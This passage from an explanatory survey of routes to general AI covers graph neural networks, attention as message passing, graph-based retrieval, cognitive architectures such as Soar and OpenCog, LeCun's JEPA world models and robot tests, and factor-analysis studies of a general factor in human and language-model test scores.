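The proof covers only decisions that do not change the environment, so it applies to predicting a recovery but not to prescribing a drug. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to series of decisions that do change the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that can pursue many goals in one fixed environment. These agents must know what their actions lead to, but not how the variables at any one moment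 affect each other. How much causal knowledge a general agent needs therefore depends on whether "general" means handling many goals or many changes in the world.

### Networks that pass messages

Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, wanted networks to have a built-in tendency to reason about objects and their relations. One of their examples is a network that takes a list of eight planets as input. The order of the list does not affect how the planets move, but in the worst case an ordinary fully connected network would have to learn each of the 40,320 possible orders separately, which would waste a great deal of training.

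A graph neural network avoids the problem. It keeps a vector h for every node and updates all of the vectors in rounds:

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \phi\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{j \in N(i)} \psi(h_i, h_j)\Big)$$

N(i) is the set of neighbours of node i. The function ψ computes a message to node i from each neighbour j. The network adds up the messages, so their order does not matter, and the function φ combines the total with the node's old vector.

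Battaglia and colleagues illustrate this with balls joined by springs. Each message represents the force from one spring, the sum represents the total force on a ball, and the update represents the ball's new position and speed. If one spring pulls a ball to the right with a force of 3 and another pulls it to the left with a force of 1, the total force is 2 to the right. Information travels one link per round, so after five rounds a ball's vector can reflect what is happening five springs away.

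The network uses the same two functions everywhere, so whatever it learns about one spring applies to all of them. A scene with four balls, each joined to the other three, provides 12 examples of how one ball affects another. The same network can also handle more balls. Battaglia and colleagues review earlier experiments in which graph networks trained to predict a single step could simulate thousands of steps and stayed accurate on systems with half or twice as many objects. In Marcus's copying experiment, by contrast, nothing the network learned about one digit carried over to another.

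These models are still deep learning, since the functions ψ and φ are normally neural networks trained by gradient descent. Battaglia and colleagues hope to get the benefits of both engineering by hand and learning from data, and reject the idea that researchers must choose between them.

Someone or something has to supply the graph, which can be difficult. Chemists know which atoms in a molecule share a bond, but a photograph does not come with a list of objects and relations. Battaglia and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no single method could reliably extract separate objects from raw images. They also acknowledged that graphs are awkward for representing recursion and conditional steps, which ordinary programs handle easily.

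### Attention as message passing

A transformer gets around the missing graph by linking every token to every other token. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, shows that attention is message passing on this fully connected graph, and *X-LogSMask* (2026) states the same result as a theorem. The message from token j to token i is the vector V h_j multiplied by an attention weight:

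$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Q h_i \cdot K h_j)}{\sum_{k} \exp(Q h_i \cdot K h_k)}$$

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the network learns in training. The product Q h_i · K h_j is a score for how relevant token j is to token i, and the formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. In "The dog chased the ball because it was bored", the scores for "it" might be 2 for "dog", 1 for "ball" and 0 for "it" itself. If we ignore the other words, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the new vector for "it" draws mostly on "dog". A transformer runs several such calculations in parallel, so it can track different kinds of relation. Models that generate text also block messages from later tokens to earlier ones.

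In a typical graph neural network, the input graph determines which nodes exchange messages. A transformer learns how to weight the links and recalculates the weights for each new text. Within deep learning, the disagreement is about whether people should supply the structure or the network should learn it. Some methods fall in between, such as giving a transformer extra inputs that indicate the structure without enforcing it. Unlike the arrows in Pearl's graphs, learned links are not necessarily causal, because a large attention weight means only that the calculation draws heavily on a token.

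Linking every token to every other takes a lot of computation, since a text of 1,000 tokens has about a million ordered pairs, but current chips are extremely good at this kind of regular calculation. Joshi reports that graph neural networks are orders of magnitude slower to train because their irregular links suit the chips badly. Joshi also cites evidence that large transformers can learn some of the assumptions that designers build into graph networks, such as that nearby things matter most. That fits the Bitter Lesson, but Joshi attributes part of the transformer's success to a "hardware lottery", in which the winning design is the one that suits the available machines. If so, the success of transformers is weaker evidence against building in structure than it first appears.

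### Looking up facts in a graph

A knowledge graph usually stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). An LLM already has many such facts in its weights, but developers cannot easily update or inspect them there, so they often connect the model to an outside store, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the standard version, software cuts documents into passages, converts each one into a vector and gives the model the passages most relevant to the question.

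*How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) describes a graph-based alternative, LightRAG. LightRAG picks out keywords for the things and relations in the question, finds the matching nodes and links, and adds their immediate neighbours. The model then uses these results to write its answer.

A graph should be most useful when the answer requires several facts. Suppose someone asks which river runs through the city where the discoverer of polonium was born. A search can follow links from polonium to Marie Curie, from her to Warsaw and from Warsaw to the Vistula. Ordinary retrieval could easily miss a passage about the Vistula because the passage is unlikely to mention polonium.

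Writing the triples by hand would take enormous effort, as it did for Cyc, but an LLM can now do much of the work. *GraphMERT* (2025) describes GraphRAG, a system in which an LLM extracts entities and their links from a set of documents. The system then sorts closely connected entities into nested groups, which helps it answer broad questions about the whole collection. In GraphRAG, a deep learning model both builds and uses the graph, so the graph is more a store of information for the model than an alternative to deep learning.

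The measured benefits are mixed. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) compared several designs and found that searching a ready-made knowledge graph alone put a correct result first only 14% of the time. Ordinary text retrieval scored at least 44% on every measure. The best graph-based design combined a ready-made graph with vector search. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) found that ordinary retrieval matched or beat graphs on simple factual questions.

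Links in a graph can lead a retrieval system to irrelevant material. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example of a question about climate change that brings up passages on economic policy. In its tests, 63% of what ordinary retrieval found was relevant, compared with 37–55% for the graph systems.

Graphs may work better than ordinary retrieval when documents often refer to each other. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) compared the two on US federal regulations, which are full of nested sections and cross-references. The graph system answered 19 of 20 questions correctly and completely, while ordinary retrieval answered five. The difference is large, but 20 questions about one set of documents are too few to show how well the result would hold for other material.

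## The case for many cooperating parts

Symbolic rules, probabilistic programs and causal graphs each add one kind of component to deep learning. Researchers in a broader tradition think a general mind is made of many different parts, so the main design problem is how those parts divide the work and share results.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described the mind as a huge collection of simple processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent on its own. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder relies on others that choose a spot, add blocks and determine when to stop. Adding a block takes further agents that find it, pick it up and put it in place, none of which has any information about towers. Minsky thought intelligence came from the diversity of such agents, and that no single principle would explain it. This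 view is nearly the opposite of the Bitter Lesson. The book offered a way of thinking about minds more than a testable theory.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor gave a narrower account. He described a module as fast and automatic, handling one kind of information without access to most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear to have different lengths because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look different after the viewer has measured them, because the knowledge that they are equal doesn't reach the visual module. Fodor applied this account only to perception and language processing, so it gives limited support to the idea of building general intelligence from modules. He thought general reasoning could not be modular, because almost any fact might be relevant to a belief.

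### A decision cycle in Soar

Cognitive architectures specify a mind's parts precisely enough to run as a program. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing Soar, one of the best known, in the early 1980s. Soar has a working memory for the current situation and a long-term memory of if-then rules. Later versions added separate memories for facts and past experiences.

All of Soar's thinking happens in a repeating decision cycle. Suppose it has a five-litre jug, a three-litre jug and a tap, and has to end up with exactly one litre in the small jug:

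1. Soar updates working memory from its inputs, which show that both jugs are empty.
2. Every rule that matches the situation applies at once. The rule "if a jug is not full, propose filling it" produces two proposals.
3. Other rules compare the proposals. One might reject any action that undoes the previous one.
4. A fixed procedure chooses a proposal on the basis of these comparisons.
5. Further rules carry out the choice by changing working memory or sending a command to a motor, and the next cycle begins.

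Here the rules give no reason to prefer either jug, so the fourth step fails. Soar responds to this impasse by treating the choice as a new problem and working on it with the same cycle, for example by simulating the results of each action. It can reach the goal in four moves if it starts by filling the small jug, pours it into the large one, fills the small jug again and tops up the large one. Starting with the large jug takes at least six moves. Soar then stores its conclusion as a new rule, a process called chunking, so it will not reach the same impasse again.

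Soar shows that a few general parts can serve many purposes, since researchers have used the same cycle to solve puzzles, control robots and fly simulated aircraft. But Soar's knowledge came mostly from people. The program that flew the aircraft needed thousands of hand-written rules, and the same need to write knowledge by hand held back Cyc.

### Parts that rescue one another

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, thinks the parts must help with each other's unfinished work, not just exchange finished answers. In his view, every general method eventually has too many possibilities to try. A logic engine has too many inferences, and a program that searches for other programs has too many candidates. He uses the term "cognitive synergy" for a design in which other parts can detect when one is stuck and help it.

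Goertzel's OpenCog designs store knowledge in a shared graph so that their parts can work together. If the logic engine has a million possible next steps, an attention mechanism can point it to ideas that have recently been useful, and a pattern learner can suggest a missing premise. A language model that calls a calculator lacks this kind of cooperation, because the calculator cannot help with a half-finished argument.

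DreamCoder offers some small-scale evidence for synergy, since it did worse when either its neural network or its library was removed. OpenCog has produced nothing comparable to the leading deep learning systems. Goertzel has argued that much of the benefit appears only once all the important parts are in place, so incomplete systems will look unimpressive. He may be right, but his argument also means that disappointing results are only weak evidence against the theory.

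### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun accepts the need for many parts but wants deep learning to supply nearly all of them. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) divides an agent into six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would happen after a proposed series of actions.
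- The cost module calculates a single number for how bad a state is. It adds an intrinsic cost, for things like damage or low battery, to the output of a "critic" that predicts future intrinsic costs.
- Short-term memory records states and their costs, which also provides training data for the critic.
- The actor proposes actions.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

Suppose a robot has to reach a cup on the far side of a hot stove, and each step except the one that reaches the cup adds a penalty of 1. The actor first proposes reaching straight across, which takes two steps. The world model predicts that the first step would put the arm over a hot ring, which adds 10, so the total penalty is 11. A route around the stove takes four steps and has a penalty of 3. The actor chooses this route but carries out only its first step. The robot then looks again and makes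 a new plan, in case the world model was wrong.

The actor cannot compare every possible plan because there are too many. LeCun therefore makes every module differentiable, so gradients can pass through it. The actor can then calculate how a slight change to each action would affect the predicted cost, and improve the whole plan in small steps. This is gradient descent again, but it adjusts the actions while the weights stay fixed.

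Planning like this is slow, and the agent has only one world model, so it can think carefully about only one task at a time. LeCun proposes training a separate network to imitate the plans, so the agent can later act without planning. Soar's chunking similarly turns slow deliberation into a quick response.

Gradients can train most of this design. Designers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, which LeCun wants to protect from learning so that the agent's basic drives cannot drift. People also choose the six modules and how they connect, but the agent's knowledge of the world comes from training. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes LeCun telling the Financial Times in January 2026 that "we learn everything". He rejects LLMs as the route to human-level intelligence, but he does not side with people who want to add a logic engine.

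The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis wants symbolic reasoning. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026), he objects that a world model can predict what might happen but cannot determine what an agent should do when its goals conflict. LeCun's answer would be the cost module, which adds up several weighted costs. But the configurator has to set those weights, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed how to build and train the configurator among the unsolved problems. The systems researchers have tested so far mostly combine perception, a world model and a search for actions that lead to a goal image.

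### Predicting representations

An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because there are few enough tokens to list, but a video has too many possible next frames for that. A network that has to output one frame, and is trained to minimize squared error, does best by averaging the possibilities. A pixel that is equally likely to be black or white comes out grey, and the picture blurs. LeCun also considers predicting most of the detail a waste of effort, since a driver needs to anticipate other cars but not the movement of every leaf.

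His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns the current frame into a vector, and a predictor network uses this vector and the planned action to predict the vector for the next frame. The loss compares the predicted vector with the encoder's vector for the actual next frame, so the encoder can leave out the leaves.

The encoder could cheat by giving every frame the same vector, which would make prediction perfect and useless. Researchers call this collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, prevent it with a second term in the loss:

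$$\text{loss} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda R(Z)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the actual one. R(Z) measures how far the vectors for many frames are from a bell-shaped spread in every direction, and λ, usually 0.1, is its weight. If all the vectors are the same, the first term is zero but the second is large.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to it, often by guessing repeatedly. Suppose the gripper should move 6 cm to the right, and the first guesses are −4, 1, 3, 5 and 9 cm. The search keeps the three closest guesses, 3, 5 and 9 cm, which average about 5.7 cm, and makes its next guesses around that value. Maes and colleagues trained a model with just 15 million weights on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than world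 models built on a large pretrained encoder, though only in simple simulated tasks such as pushing a block into position.

LeCun told MIT Technology Review that a generative model that tries to predict every detail of the future "will fail", according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). This looks too strong as a general claim. Modern video generators avoid blurry output by producing one plausible future at a time instead of an average of many. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a generative model that produces up to a minute of detailed video, keeps the scene consistent in three dimensions, and improves with more computation. But a realistic video is not necessarily a good basis for choosing actions.

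Tests of planning favour LeCun's view. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) trained the same small predictor on top of several encoders and used each combination to control a simulated robot. The robot almost always succeeded at opening a drawer or closing a door with the two JEPA encoders, but usually failed with encoders trained to reconstruct pixels or match related inputs.

### Results on real robots

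In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. In two laboratories that were new to the model, a robot arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials and did the same with a box in 65%.

The V-JEPA team also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed the pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action, although it evaluated ten times as many options. It succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box in that laboratory. The team had adapted Cosmos for the comparison and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it, so specialists in video generation might have got better results.

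People also helped the robot with pick-and-place tasks by giving it a picture of each intermediate stage as well as the final goal. In LeCun's full design, a higher-level world model would produce these subgoals, much as a cook thinks "mix the batter" before thinking about hand movements.

The newest results come from Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, who trained models of up to 8 billion weights on data from 12 types of robot and supplied only a picture of the end result. They also tested π0-FAST and π0.5, two relatives of the π0 model in the Tufts experiment:

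| | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The π models received written instructions instead of pictures, so the comparison is not direct. π0.5 may have failed at lifting partly because the word "lift" is rare in its training data.

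Zholus and colleagues also found a scaling law. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion weights accurately predicted the errors of the two larger models. It also suggested that the models were close to the lowest error their data and training method allowed, though training them to predict further ahead reduced that minimum. So LeCun's approach competes with LLMs but not really with scaling, because it also relies on a general objective on which models improve with more computation.

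These world models are still fragile. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that planning success fell sharply for most models after mild changes to the appearance of a scene. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that a model could guide planning only when the target was close to the end of its predicted sequence, although predicting all the way to the target extended the range to at least twenty steps. The successes also depend partly on the rest of the system. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), success in a simulated maze rose from 77.1% to 91.0% when the system could revise its plan along the way. That is good evidence for cooperating parts, since the world model was the same in both cases.

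### The four-year-old's data

LeCun often argues that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone, because a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through vision as an LLM gets from text. He repeated the argument in an interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in November 2026. A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of about 115 terabytes.

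The multiplication is right, but bytes measure storage, not information. Recording a blank wall for 16,000 hours at the same rate would also produce 115 terabytes, and a child could learn almost nothing from it. Most of what children see is nearly identical to what they saw a second earlier. Text is repetitive too, but probably much less so.

LeCun also says that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the public text on the internet. But Villalobos and colleagues estimate 300 trillion tokens, which would take up 900 terabytes, almost eight times the child's total.

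The amount of visual data does not seem to be the main thing missing from video models. V-JEPA 2 trained on about 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and it is far less capable than the child. Children born blind receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data, yet they grow up with general intelligence, helped by touch and hearing. Children plausibly learn more from each hour because they act on the world and choose what to look at, but that is a difference in how they learn, and it makes the number of bytes matter much less.

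The conclusion also applies only to text, and many current models, including Atlas, also train on images and video. To rule those models out, LeCun needs his separate claim, reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, that generative methods work for language but fail on "continuous, noisy data". The planning experiments give that claim some support, but the comparison with a child does not. LeCun is not always so categorical about LLMs, and in June 2026 he said that better language models could be one path to human-level AI, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

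### Language and reasoning in the brain

The human brain seems to handle language and reasoning separately. Using brain scans, the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues have found a network of areas, mostly on the left side, that responds strongly when people read or hear sentences but very little when they do arithmetic or hold things in working memory. Another network becomes more active as many kinds of problem get harder. Similarly, some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do sums, play chess and reason about causes.

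Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues applied this to AI in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024). They distinguished knowing the rules and patterns of a language from using it to reason, draw on knowledge and understand other people. They judged LLMs to be close to human level in knowing a language but uneven in using it, and suggested that a human-like system might need separate mechanisms for each. Later gains from reinforcement learning fit their doubts that text prediction alone is enough, but those gains didn't require a separate reasoning module.

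The paper leaves open whether designers should build the separate mechanisms in or let them form during training. In the brain, specialized regions can come from learning. Literate adults have a small area that responds especially to written words, and writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced an area for it. Researchers have also rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, and the ferrets could use the area to see.

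Artificial networks can specialize in the same way. Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained one network to recognize both faces and objects. It developed largely separate groups of units for the two tasks, although it wasn't designed to and a single algorithm trained all its weights. So the separation of language and reasoning in the brain doesn't show that they need different learning methods.

Different parts of the brain appear to learn in different ways. The hippocampus can store an event after one experience, while the cortex generally changes more slowly. The basal ganglia learn from reward signals, and many neuroscientists think the cerebellum learns from errors in movement. Deep learning has close counterparts to learning from reward and from errors, but no equally good counterpart to the hippocampus, since developers usually give a model lasting memories by storing text outside the network.

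## Is intelligence one ability or many?

The brain has many specialized parts, but people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at shape puzzles and at repeating a list of digits backwards. The British psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and psychologists have since found it in nearly every large set of mental tests they have tried. Spearman attributed the pattern to a single general ability, which he called g.

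### How factor analysis works

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no such relationship. Factor analysis uses the correlations among many tests to identify a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could have produced them.

Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for digits and shape puzzles, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total 4. They then look for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always win. The four tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at ½ each, and the variance of the sum is:

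$$4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \times 1 \;+\; 12 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \times 0.5 \;=\; 1 + 1.5 \;=\; 2.5$$

The first term comes from the tests' own variances and the second from the six pairs, each counted twice. Since 2.5 is 62.5% of 4, one factor accounts for 62.5% of the variance. If the tests were unrelated, the second term would be zero and the share would be 25%, so a 25% share here would not be evidence of a common factor.

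This weighted sum is a principal component, which mixes what the tests share with what is specific to each. A common factor model separates the two. In this example, each test would correlate with the common factor at about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 gives the observed correlation of 0.5 between tests. The factor would explain 50% of the variance, and the rest would be specific to each test or due to chance. Researchers use both methods, so their percentages are not always comparable.

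Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component usually explains 40–60% of the variance in real sets of human tests. This pattern is clearly not an accident of one set of tests, because general factors from independently designed sets correlate with each other at more than 0.95 (Krakauer, 2026). Krakauer also notes that g, the general factor, strongly predicts education, job performance and health.

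### Broad abilities and separate intelligences

A general factor leaves roughly half of the variance in test scores unexplained, and particular groups of tests share some of that remainder. Vocabulary and general knowledge, for example, correlate more closely with each other than either does with shape puzzles. The American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results and in 1993 proposed a hierarchy with narrow abilities such as spelling at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle, and the general factor at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallized knowledge, which they build up over time. Psychologists later merged his hierarchy with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

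Good evidence supports the theory's broad abilities. Fluid reasoning starts to decline in early adulthood, while vocabulary usually keeps growing into middle age or later. Brain damage can also impair one ability and leave others largely intact. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but still scored above average on an IQ test. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nearly all the major individual intelligence tests now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

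The founders of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory disagreed about whether a general ability belongs at the top of its hierarchy, and Horn never accepted that one existed. Critics such as Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom also argue that many broad-ability scores add little reliable information beyond a person's general score. Factor analysis can find only the abilities that someone chose to test, so a set of tests with no music in it will never produce a musical factor.

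In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Howard Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences (linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal and intrapersonal), and he later added an eighth for understanding nature. He relied less on test scores than on other evidence, such as whether brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest, and whether some people are exceptional at only one thing. Some musical savants, for example, can play a piece after hearing it once but need help with everyday life.

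Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested the theory in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests were all strongly related to a general factor, and the others less so. Gardner objected that tests of this kind draw heavily on language and logic, even when they are meant to measure something else. That may be true, but without better tests his theory is hard to check. The savants show that in unusual cases a person can be strong in one ability and weak in others, which is compatible with abilities being correlated in the general population.

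### Why one factor need not mean one mechanism

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can produce a general factor even if the mind has no general ability. If the mind consists of 1,000 small, unrelated processes and each test uses a random 500 of them, any two tests will share about 250, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Four such tests give the same correlations as in the earlier example, and the same 62.5%, so no analysis of these correlations can show whether they come from many unrelated processes or from the single general ability Spearman proposed.

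Researchers have since suggested other explanations. Abilities may help each other develop, as when a child who reads well picks up more words and facts, which make further reading easier. Many tests may also rely on the same few processes for controlling attention. Krakauer therefore distinguishes the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the claim that a single capacity causes it. Some researchers think such a capacity exists, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain.

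Factor analysis has another limit that is important for AI. It relies on differences between people, so it cannot detect an ability that they all have or all lack. If everyone gets full marks on a test, or everyone gets zero, the scores don't vary and so cannot correlate with anything.

### General factors in AI models

Several groups have applied the same mathematics to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, stress that the analogy is mathematical, not cognitive.

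In an early study in 2023, Ryan Burnell and three colleagues examined 29 language models across 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that comprehension was the largest, with 33% of the shared variance. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 models across 12 tests and found a single factor with 65.6% of the variance. They thought "achievement" might be a better word for it than "intelligence", because it seemed to reflect acquired knowledge.

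Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied about 100 public models in the same year. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variance in the models' scores on a small set of standard benchmarks, and the first alone accounted for about 80%. The components also predicted results on other tasks, including ones where a model acts as an agent. Families of models differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training computation into ability.

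More recent analyses include Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *AGC-Bench* (2026), which covers only creative tasks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed results from July 2026.

| | Models | Tests | Variance carried by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created in 2023 or later | about 50% |
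| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

Zhu counts the same model at two reasoning settings as two entries, but the general factor was even stronger with one entry per model.

Most of these studies find one large factor, often larger than the one in people. Their results differ, partly because they use different rules for deciding when a factor is large enough to count. Maimon and colleagues found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using a more permissive rule than Zhu's. The *ADELE technical blog* also attributes the conflicting results to test sets that cover too little of intelligence. *AGC-Bench* reports that its creativity factor remains after removing the effect of a reasoning test. However, that test used only letter-string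 puzzles, so the factor could still be mostly general ability.

### What the models have in common

The size of the factor is less impressive than it looks, because mixing old and new AI models in a study can make unrelated skills correlate. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14, since both increase with age. Suppose the old models average 40 on each of two tests and the new ones average 80. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two tests are uncorrelated. With equal numbers of old and new models, the difference between generations contributes 20² = 400 to the variance of each test, and the spread within generations contributes 10² = 100. The two tests will therefore correlate at 400/500, or 0.8, which is close to the average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data.

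Zhu found that release date alone could account for about half of the variation in models' scores on the general factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of the tests' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to measure the drop reliably. Kearns adjusted an older set of scores for model size instead, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. These adjustments probably remove too much, because later and larger models really are better. But they suggest that the factor partly measures how much money and research went into a model. The models also share much of their design and training text, and their developers try to improve them on everything at once.

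Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers improve them all.

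The evidence does not clearly show whether intelligence is one ability or many. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, only slightly lower than the 0.79 within a category, as one would expect if a single ability underlay them all. But it also found a second, much weaker component. Models that scored highly on it were good at agentic tasks and poor at vision and some mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents, and suggests that this focus did not automatically make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

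Krakauer found that the first component's share fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, which may suggest that general ability had begun to split into separate abilities. However, the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, far too few to be confident.

In a more informative test, Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and tried to predict models' scores on it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small and disappeared with another type of statistical model, but it suggests that a single number doesn't capture all the differences in models' abilities.

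A different ability would not necessarily need a different method in either world. In the contingent world, developers could still train every ability into the same network if they could pay for the data and computation. But they would not get the improvement on untrained tasks that many supporters of scaling hope for.

### Ability profiles

Instead of asking how models differ from each other, some researchers compare them with people, one ability at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models from OpenAI in their ten domains, each worth 10 points:

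| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now old, but Hendrycks and colleagues had not added any newer ones to their website by August 2026. The total of 57 is therefore a poor guide to today's best systems.

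*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines domain scores using averages that penalize imbalance, instead of adding them up. For scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, but the geometric mean, the square root of 90 × 10, is only 30. Combining a range of such averages gives GPT-5 a score of about 24%. Whether this is fairer depends on the job. A missing ability causes failure on tasks that need it but doesn't matter for other tasks, and no single formula can account for both cases.

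The strong general factor and the very uneven profile are compatible. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 could store long-term memories. If every model in a study fails a test, factor analysis cannot detect the gap. A general factor could therefore explain 90% of the variance among models that all lack something essential.

AI's uneven abilities show that people's experience of other people is a bad guide to AI. A person who can solve hard mathematics problems can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation, but a model that can solve them may not. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI will probably keep this odd mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities, and that general intelligence is a broad range of achievements that can only be reduced to one scale arbitrarily.

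An uneven profile is much weaker evidence that a model needs new methods. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains. GPT-5, which still relies on deep learning, made substantial progress in three of them but none in the fourth, memory storage.

Google DeepMind published its own list of abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026). The paper divides cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list deliberately covers only what a system can do, not how it does it.

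Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on private tasks that it cannot have seen in training, and giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's score in each faculty would be the percentage of those people it beats. The examples in their paper are hypothetical, and they have not yet published a real model's scores across the faculties. Good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are scarce, so Google launched a public contest to create some, announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

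Burnell and colleagues expect a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. If people's scores on the ten faculties followed a bell curve and each pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one person in 11 would meet that standard.

### The dispute over the word "general"

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that AGI had already arrived. They assume that individual people have general intelligence, although nobody knows everything or excels at every task. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do, too" (quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, 2026).

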